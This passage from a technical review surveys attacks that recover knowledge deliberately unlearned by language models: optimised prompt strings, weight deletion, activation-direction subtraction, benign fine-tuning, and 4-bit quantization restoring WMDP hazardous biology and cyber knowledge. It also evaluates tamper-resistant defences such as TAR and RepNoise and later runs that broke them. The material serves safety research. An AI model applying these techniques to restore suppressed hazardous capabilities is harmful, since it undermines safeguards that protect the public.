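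The adapted string raised RMU's score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The other attacks needed access to the model's internals. One deleted the small set of weights that mattered most for the suppression (0.9% of the weights for RMU). Another found the direction in which the unlearned model's activations differed from the original's at each layer and subtracted it while the model ran.

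| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Subtracting a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

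Subtracting the directions restored everything RMU had taken away, without any training. Training on the ten unrelated examples from the retain set lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With a thousand such examples, all three models recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning methods "primarily obscure knowledge rather than eliminate it", a flaw that researchers had already found in safety training.

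The case is very strong for RMU. It is weaker for the optimised string alone, because test-taking shortcuts can produce a similar score. Feng and colleagues found that such gains can vanish when the model has to write out its answers. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues found that some strings restored the model's ability to converse, but it often gave wrong answers confidently, while the strings that raised the score most did not always restore coherent conversation. NPO's figures are lower throughout, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign of deeper unlearning, though NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

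Newer evidence counts against that reading of NPO. Anthropic researchers looked inside 23 models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). They ignored the answer letters and compared the probability each model gave to each answer's text. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. In models trained with NPO and three other methods, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the network before the last layers suppressed it. In a few of the models, resetting dozens of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to the top.

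An unlearned model may hide knowledge by some means other than refusal, even if similar attacks work against both. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search for a refusal direction (a single pattern of activations that makes a model decline to answer) in models unlearned by six methods. Only one model had a clean refusal direction, and removing it reduced that model's refusal rate from 98% to zero.

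In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) found RMU much harder to break. They applied five unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B and recorded the highest WMDP-Bio accuracy achieved by any of a set of prompt attacks, including the adapted search by Łucki and colleagues. On Llama, accuracy rose from 25.0% to only 28.1% with RMU, but from 26–33% to 49–62% with the other four methods. On Zephyr, RMU reached 36.4%, far below the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues obtained with the same base model. Either the two RMU models or the two searches must have differed.

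Llama's resistance came with a large loss of harmless knowledge. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to help write 100 safe, expert-level biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. The original Llama answered all of them correctly, while the RMU version answered 26% correctly, which is what guessing would give. RMU also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 60% to 40%. A model that knows this little biology gives an attacker little to recover, but it is also of little use to a biologist. On Zephyr, RMU barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad exam, but lowered the score on the biology questions from 98% to 47%.

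### Facts about invented authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested unlearning on much smaller pieces of information. They taught Llama-3.2-3B the TOFU biographies of 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn some of them. They compared six methods. Two changed only the prompt and did badly as the number of authors grew. The other four changed the weights: NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

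The attacks used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. On the ordinary test, NPO and AltPO scored 0.919 for "forget quality", SimNPO 0.999 and RMU 0.765, where 1 is the best possible. The score is a p-value, so a high one means that a statistical test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and a model that had never trained on those authors. With only 40 questions, such a test can easily miss a difference.

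A second language model then wrote adversarial prompts in eight styles, including role play, claims of authority and sentences to complete. A third model compared each response with the true answer and scored the leak from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.2 counted as a success. When a prompt failed, the attacking model rewrote it and tried again. On average the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU. Against the model before unlearning, they succeeded 87.5% of the time. Microsoft's own account, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes the result as a gap between appearing to forget information and making that information resistant to recovery.

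Simple prompts caused much of the leakage. Prompts in the "direct" style succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, about as often as role play. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded least often, at 45% to 70%. The unlearning methods also differed in which questions leaked. Across 320 matched attempts, the correlation between any two methods' leak scores was never above 0.29. That is odd if each method had only superficially hidden the same facts, and it may reflect noise in the scoring.

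To check the scoring, one annotator read ten of the 1,280 responses without knowing the method, the attack or the automatic judge's score. The annotator agreed with the judge on seven. Of the other three, two were plausible but false answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and one gave away the information but scored 0.19, just under the threshold. Gupta and colleagues also found that the judge's scores correlated strongly (0.92) with word overlap with the true answers, but a false answer can share most of its words with a true one, as "She was born in Oslo" does with "She was born in Lima".

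The comparison with 87.5% also omits a useful baseline, which is how often the attacks would "succeed" against a model that had never seen the two authors. That rate would not be zero. In the example Gupta and colleagues use to illustrate recovery, the model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from the name. The attacking system also relied on the judge to determine when to stop, which a real attacker who lacks the answer could not do. The study makes a good case that high scores on ordinary tests do not imply resistance to adversarial prompts, but its exact success rates are less reliable.

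Translation was a much weaker attack. When Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, without adversarial framing, they counted leaks in 33 of 1,116 responses. They detected leaks by word overlap alone, which can easily miss a correct answer in another language.

### Why the results differ

All these comparisons except Eraser's test RMU, so the choice of unlearning method cannot explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on unseen requests succeeded no more than 11% of the time against RMU on Llama-3.1. Gupta and colleagues reported a failure rate of 84.3% for RMU, and Łucki and colleagues undid it completely.

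Much of the difference lies in what counts as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues required a written response that a classifier judged harmful, so a model that outputs gibberish on dangerous topics counts as resisting the attack, even if its weights still hold every fact. Łucki and colleagues did not require a written response, so an attack could succeed by extracting knowledge from a model that could no longer write a sentence. Many of their successful attacks would have counted as failures under Zhang and colleagues' standard. The length of the answer also matters, because suppression can disrupt a set of instructions at any of its hundreds of words, whereas a birthplace takes only two or three.

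The attacks on harmful answers were also designed to defeat refusals. GCG normally searches for a string that makes the model begin with a phrase like "Sure", and Safe Unlearning makes such openings improbable in answers to harmful questions. This can't fully explain the low success rates, because forcing the opening words did not work either. But RMU had also looked secure against GCG until Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to it. In the work described here, nobody made an equivalent effort against Eraser or Safe Unlearning, so the low success rates are best read as results against known attacks.

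The remaining disagreement comes from how much access the attacker has to the model. On Llama-3.1, Zhang and colleagues' version of circuit breaking let through at most 7% of attacks on unseen requests. When Che and colleagues tested another version, prompts recovered almost nothing, but tampering with the model recovered nearly everything. Both results can be correct, and they matter to different developers. A company that keeps its weights private mainly needs the model not to write the harmful answer, and suppression helps with that. Shankar and colleagues argue that suppression is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge has to be truly forgotten.

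Keeping the weights private protects a model less when a similar model is already public. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to search for their optimised string, but the string is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a prompt. The company's protection therefore depends on how well strings found on a public model work on a private one that has unlearned the same material.

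## When further training restores unlearned knowledge

Fine-tuning could destroy an ability, or leave it in place and change what the model does with it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled some abilities directly into a network's weights, like a program, and trained others in with strings from an artificial grammar. They took one model that could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

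Fine-tuning mostly left the models' old abilities intact and added a small correction, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. If $C$ is the original ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(C(x))$. The wrapper often occupied only a few weights or neurons, and deleting those brought the old behaviour back. A few steps of training on part of the original data also restored it.

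If unlearning also adds a wrapper, an attacker can restore the knowledge with any training that disturbs the wrapper, without having to teach it again. This would explain how ten unrelated examples restored most of Zephyr's biology knowledge. The evidence for large language models is indirect, though, because the experiments used mostly toy problems, with a check on models trained on simple stories, and tested ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't try to destroy knowledge.

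### Which data bring it back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, asked how much an attacker needs to know about the unlearned content to restore it. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either directly with the weights or through a fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. The fine-tuning text must not contain the answers.

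In one experiment, researchers made Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, unlearn ten fictional authors from the TOFU dataset. They picked one book by each author, then trained the model further using only questions and answers that never mentioned that book. After training on text about "Promise by the Seine", the model could again name "Le Petit Sultan", another book by the same author. Nobody could guess an invented title, so the model must still have contained it. In a similar test on Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B could again produce the name Hermione Granger after training on passages that didn't mention her.

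Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning. Longer attacks were not always more successful. On TOFU, the success rate fell for every model after about 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues made Zephyr and Llama-3-8B unlearn hazardous knowledge, then fine-tuned them on general background text from public articles. GPT-4 graded their written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent (the upside-down training described earlier) from 1.27 to 6.2. Three methods that used LoRA for unlearning lowered Zephyr's score from 5.92 to between 1 and 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

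Those scores probably overstate how much knowledge came back. The unlearned models often wrote near-gibberish, so training them on any fluent text might have raised their scores, and GPT-4 graded the answers without an answer key. The experiment also lacked a control model that had never learned the material. Deeb and Roger's experiments, which scored separate facts against known answers, are better evidence that knowledge survives. With RMU, the attack easily restored multiple-choice answers but not the ability to complete sentences on the topic.

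To see why loosely related text works, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B memorise long lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn them. Unlearning makes each word less likely after the words before it, but it may leave the link between two words intact. The attack text stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark", yet the model started writing "Mark" again. The longest attack recovered the pair every time when it had appeared seven times in each list, 23% of the time when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. Content that a model has rarely seen may therefore be harder to bring back this way.

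They also varied the attack text. Lists of English names ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair 100% of the time, women's names 20%, and gibberish 9%. Japanese text also recovered it only 9% of the time, even though it ended in "Anthony".

That last result fits a later argument, made in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), that the form of the text matters more than its subject. The paper re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose original results indicated the opposite. BLUR's developers trained once through each dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so some attacks ran for more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and compared the best result from each, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, training on "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much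 knowledge as training on passages about Harry.

The next experiment tested whether the form or the subject of the training data matters more for recovery. A Llama-2 model had unlearned ten TOFU authors, and the attacks tried to recover each author's full name from a date and place of birth. One attack trained the model on other facts about the same authors, in sentences that could include their names. The other trained it on questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first attack recovered none of the names however long it ran, while the second recovered them within a few updates.

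Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words the unlearning suppressed. Every answer began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed that phrase more than the name that followed. Once the attack restored the phrase, the model produced the name again. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the names themselves and the attack stopped working, which supports the explanation.

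However, TOFU is unusually repetitive. On BLUR's datasets, the measured similarity in form between attack text and test questions varied only from 0.18 to 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1, too narrow a range to explain much. The TOFU result still matters to a company that sells fine-tuning, because a filter for forbidden topics would miss the more effective attack.

### Training only on what the model kept

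An attacker might not need any text about the missing content. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted* by fine-tuning unlearned models on the retain set alone. They used image classifiers, which sort photos into categories, not generative models. Classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch, so every attack could have a proper control.

In one experiment, researchers took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A control model retrained without those pictures recognised about half of them. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on them to roughly the same level. The researchers then trained all the models further on the retain set (the training pictures that were not meant to be forgotten). The unlearned models now recognised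 nearly 100% of the forgotten pictures, while the control stayed at about 50%. Both had the same extra training, so the difference must come from something the unlearned models had kept.

The test worked only with unusual pictures. A model will recognise an ordinary airplane photo it has never seen, so forgetting that photo makes no visible difference. A standard privacy test, which predicts whether a picture was in the training data, also failed to detect the problem. Its accuracy was only 52% to 55% for most of the unlearned models, compared with 50% for guessing.

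The attack was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used new photos of the same kind instead of the original training data, which an outsider may not have. It was also weaker on Imagenette, a set of larger photos, where scores for models unlearned with SCRUB rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the control fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had not removed much, so there was less to regain.

Something similar happens in language models, but less completely. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, taught two small Llama models the TOFU authors, made them unlearn some, and then trained them on the others. They measured extraction strength,

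$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer and $k$ is how much of it the model has to see before it can complete the rest word for word. On the smaller Llama, with one billion weights, the score rose from 0.105 to 0.412 for RMU and from 0.086 to 0.284 for gradient ascent. The retrained control did not move from about 0.064. On a Llama three times the size, RMU rose only from 0.054 to 0.123. The retained questions also have the same format as the forgotten ones, which by Yoon and colleagues' account should make the attack easier.

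### How far the weights move, and which ones

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed two ways to predict whether unlearning will last, so that a developer doesn't have to run every attack. Both compare the weights before unlearning, $\theta_0$, with the weights after it, $\theta_u$. One is the L2 distance, $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Methods whose unlearning was easily reversed had moved the weights only a short distance.

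The other is linear mode connectivity. It tests models along the straight line between the two sets of weights,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if accuracy holds up along the whole straight line between their weights, and separated by a barrier if it collapses partway. A barrier separated the original classifier from the retrained control, but not from the model unlearned with SCRUB. Without a barrier, further training can easily move the weights back toward the original model. However, the distance the weights moved during unlearning predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the presence of a barrier. A method that Siddiqui and colleagues designed to create a barrier moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them far.

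Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't reflect which weights have changed. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, and moved its weights almost as far as their own unlearning method did (404 against 443). The noise removed almost no cybersecurity knowledge, lowering the model's score only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Further training then brought none back, which made the model look robust even though it had barely unlearned anything. Distance therefore means little unless the model has actually unlearned something, as the classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues compared mostly had.

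Results from the larger Llama pose a more direct challenge. An older method that deletes selected neurons moved the model's weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO did, yet the model regained more unlearned knowledge than it did after NPO when the attacker trained on both the forget and retain sets.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose the forget-retain alignment gap. For each weight $W_{ij}$, which carries input $j$ of a layer to output $i$, they calculate how much it matters for each kind of text:

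$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the typical sizes of that input on forget-set and retain-set text, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D$ for the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, the gap is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

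The cosine measures whether two lists of numbers follow the same pattern, regardless of their overall scale. A high score means that unlearning mainly changed weights that matter for the forget set.

The score is based on the idea that training can change a weight only when its input is active. If a weight's input is active on the forgotten text but inactive on the retained text, training on the retained text won't change that weight, so any change unlearning made to it will last. This argument is weaker when the attacker has some of the forget set, because that text activates the inputs again.

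Across 30 unlearned Llama models, Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.78 between the gap and the amount recovered, compared with −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would score −1. Six of the models come from their own unlearning method, which deletes weights chosen on the same principle. Without those six, the correlations are −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

Chen and colleagues make a stronger case against relying on distance than for using the gap instead. The scores they publish for individual models do not support the strong correlations they report for the gap. When their own method is excluded, those scores reproduce the reported correlations for distance, −0.36 on the smaller Llama and +0.13 on the larger. But they give only about −0.3 for the gap on each model, where the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71, and rounding cannot fully explain the difference.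 Among methods that change most weights slightly, the gap is even misleading, because RMU has the highest average score on both Llamas but regains the most knowledge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap separates deletion methods from the rest much better than it ranks the rest.

Linear mode connectivity did worse than either on language models. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in any of 42 models, some unlearned with easily reversed methods and others with their own more resistant one.

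### Training settings and time

The same unlearned model can look secure or defenceless depending on how the attacker trains it. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The attacker had both the forget and retain sets. These are the extraction strengths on the smaller Llama, where "deletion" is their own method:

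| Attack | Retrained control | RMU | NPO | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Lowest learning rate, 1 epoch | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Second lowest, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Middle, 1 epoch | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| Second highest, 1 epoch | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| Highest, 1 epoch | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
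| Second lowest, 3 epochs | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| Second lowest, 5 epochs | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| Second lowest, 10 epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

A failed attack is informative only if the same attack works on a model known to contain the knowledge. RMU looks like the safest method in the table at the lowest learning rate, but it is by far the worst at the next one up. The attack at the lowest rate was too weak to restore anything, even from a model that still held most of the answers, so it could not show whether a model had lost them. Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no method's score rises by at least 0.10. At the highest learning rate, the attack failed because it damaged every model's general ability so badly that none could reproduce much of anything.

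The optimiser, the rule that turns each batch of examples into changes to the weights, also made a large difference. Of the five that Chen and colleagues tried, two barely changed the models and two damaged them. Only the fifth recovered much knowledge, raising RMU to 0.597. They conclude that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate, but they ran all five at the highest learning rate in the table. One of the two damaging optimisers had worked in the successful attacks at lower rates, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the learning rate.

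Training on the forget and retain sets together restored much more knowledge than training on either alone or on a paraphrase of the forget set. This may be partly because one epoch through both sets takes about ten times as many steps as one through the forget set. But training on the retain set alone takes almost as many steps, and it restored little in these models. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA recovered the forgotten names in their experiments faster than training the whole model did.

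During longer attacks, the retrained control also learned about the authors from the attacker's data, and its score reached 0.365 after ten epochs. The other models' lead over the control is therefore a better guide to what they had kept than their scores alone. RMU's lead was already large after one epoch. The other two methods' leads grew more slowly, but after ten epochs both scored more than twice as high as the control.

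### Recovery through compression

Unlearned knowledge can also return without any training. To run a language model on an ordinary computer, people usually quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected a retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted content at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

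The table shows how closely models could continue passages from the novels, where 100 is a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained control | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The control did not change, so compression was not producing the text by itself. Two 4-bit methods more elaborate than simple rounding gave much the same result as rounding on the news articles.

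Rounding explains the effect. With $N$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits the step $\Delta$ is 25, so weights of 3 and 10 both round to 0. If unlearning had moved a weight from 3 to 10, rounding would erase the change. With 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the two weights round to different values. Developers keep the changes from unlearning small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. One common unlearning benchmark uses a peak learning rate 30 times lower than the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the original model rounded to 4 bits.

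On the news articles, compression repaired some of the damage from unlearning. One model's score on questions about knowledge it was supposed to retain rose from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the 48.2 that the original model scored after compression. A developer who checked only general ability after compressing the model would see an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. The unlearning then survived compression much better, but the results depended heavily on the settings. One model could no longer continue the novels at all after compression, but it also scored zero on a test of general trivia.

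*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confirms the problem on Llama-2-7B with the same two datasets. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning often made changes too small to survive 4-bit compression. Unlearning through LoRA held up better because it concentrates the change in a small set of added weights. LoRA is not a general solution, though, because the Zephyr models that Hu and colleagues unlearned with it regained most of their scores after a little fine-tuning.

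Not every method fails this way. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by altering a model's internal activations, reports no consistent recovery after compression to 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that with its method, 4-bit compression raised word-for-word recall of the news articles by only 4.7 points, to 5.8, and did not raise recall of the novels.

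A model can also keep unlearned knowledge suppressed under compression but regain it through further training. Siddiqui and colleagues compressed the same kind of image classifiers that had regained nearly all their forgotten pictures through fine-tuning. Accuracy on those pictures stayed low as the number of bits fell, and the classifiers stopped working at around 8 bits.

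## Defences designed to survive fine-tuning

RMU, NPO and most other unlearning methods train a model to behave well at release, and their losses have no term for its behaviour after further training by someone else. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build resistance to later training into the model itself. A developer who publishes the weights can add this resistance only before release, whereas a company that runs its customers' fine-tuning can also intervene during the training or repair the model afterwards.

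### Training against a simulated attacker

One way to prepare a model for an attack is to simulate the attack while building the defence. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous knowledge by pushing its activations towards random vectors, much as RMU does. They then ran 750 rounds of training, each with an inner and an outer level. At the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. At the outer level, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less:

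$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term scores the model after the attack, and the second protects its performance on harmless text. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

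The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Rewarding the model for raising the attacker's loss made that loss rise sharply for the first few steps of the attack, but it quickly fell again. Rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability, worked better. By the end of training, the simulated attackers made little progress at any point in their 64 steps.

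Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished model in 26 ways, by default for 500 steps each. Its average accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 28.1% to 35.2%. An RMU model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. But the average overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was weaker against LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training. It also lowered accuracy on the unrelated subjects in MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%. The same approach helped much less when the team used it to protect refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

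Rosati and colleagues did not simulate an attacker. Their method, representation noising (RepNoise), minimises

$$\ell_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first and last terms are the same as in ordinary unlearning. The middle term makes the model's activations on harmful text resemble random noise in every layer, whereas RMU targets one layer. The idea is that an attacker will struggle to rebuild harmful behaviour from activations that carry no information about the text. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers, which raised its harmfulness score from 0.05 to more than 0.7. With RepNoise, the score stayed at or below 0.13 at each of the three learning rates they tried.

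### Repeating the attacks

Both sets of results came from the defences' developers. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the released models again, using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack both teams had set out to resist. Their attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps. They broke both defences by changing very little.

The original tests of RepNoise used the same order of training examples every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama. They also repeated three of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had used on TAR. In the original paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. When each was run five times, all three exceeded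 60% at least once. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so misreporting was not the problem. Results vary from run to run, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the model from the most successful run.

Two further changes made the attacks succeed more consistently. The first replaced each team's own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The second, which Qi and colleagues tried on TAR, started the training more gently and tapered it off at the end.

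The gentler start also helps to explain how TAR had resisted the original attacks. The gradients in the first few steps of those attacks were enormous, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. With a gentler start, most of that disruption disappeared and the attacker's loss fell smoothly. The released model therefore still hindered the attacker at the beginning but resisted little later, a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid by rewarding entropy. This may be why TAR did well in the tests by Che and colleagues, whose fine-tuning attacks lasted 16 steps at most.

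Other results suggest that the knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning on text from the retain set also restored most of the lost accuracy. An earlier release of the TAR model went from about 25% to more than 45% accuracy without any fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers. The TAR team then released a corrected version, explaining that biology text had got into the retain set by mistake. The new version passed this test, but it often gave nonsense answers to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

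It had also lost abilities unrelated to biology, and it answered more harmful requests than the original model. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Original Llama | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

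The last two rows are evidence against the claim that removal makes a model harder to attack in general. TAR was built to keep one kind of knowledge out of reach, but it weakened the model's protection against other misuse. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have partly erased the refusals Meta had taught the model.

Qi and colleagues want claims about models to be as specific as the ratings given to safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. The version of the TAR paper they evaluated claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version claims hundreds. TamperBench has since made a wide search over attack settings part of its standard procedure. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences which suppress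 harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place also fail against attacks that involve no training.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Simulating a 64-step attack in every round is expensive. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replaced it with a single worst-case step. They look for weights at which the unlearning would survive any small change:

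$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\; \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is a forget loss, defined so that it is low when unlearning has worked, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. The attacker's change to the weights is $\delta$, and $\rho$ is the largest change that the defence considers. If $\rho$ is small, the worst change is a step straight up the slope of the forget loss, $\delta^* = \rho\,\nabla\ell_f/\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$. Substituting this into the forget term turns it into approximately

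$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

The added part penalises steepness, so training favours flat regions, where a small step in any direction does little to undo the unlearning. Other researchers had developed this technique, called sharpness-aware minimisation, to help models perform better on new data.

Fan and colleagues combined it with NPO to unlearn hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. They then ran their own relearning attacks, training the model on 20 to 60 examples from the forget set. The table gives its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, converted from the error rates they report. Zephyr scores about 64% before unlearning.

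| Attack | NPO | NPO, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, two passes | 60% | 37% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

The method clearly helps against the smallest attacks. But after a single pass through 60 examples, the model had regained about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to unlearning. None of these attacks can have lasted more than 60 steps, compared with the 500 that Tamirisa and colleagues used by default. The formula gives a reason to expect this recovery, since it limits the damage only from changes no larger than $\rho$, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved further than that. Making $\rho$ much larger does not solve this, because Fan and colleagues found that it interfered with the unlearning itself.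 Both models in the table had also lost general ability, scoring 42% to 44% on MMLU, compared with 57% for an RMU version of Zephyr.

Fan and colleagues also tested their defence against prompts, using the adapted search for adversarial strings that Łucki and colleagues had used to break RMU. The search restored much of the knowledge in the plain NPO model but, surprisingly, none in the sharpness-aware one. Plain NPO had barely changed the model's predictions for the first few words of an answer, which many jailbreaks target, while sharpness-aware training changed those too. So training a model to withstand small changes to its weights may also protect it against some prompts, although this evidence comes from one search run by the developers of the defence.

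### Distilling an unlearned model

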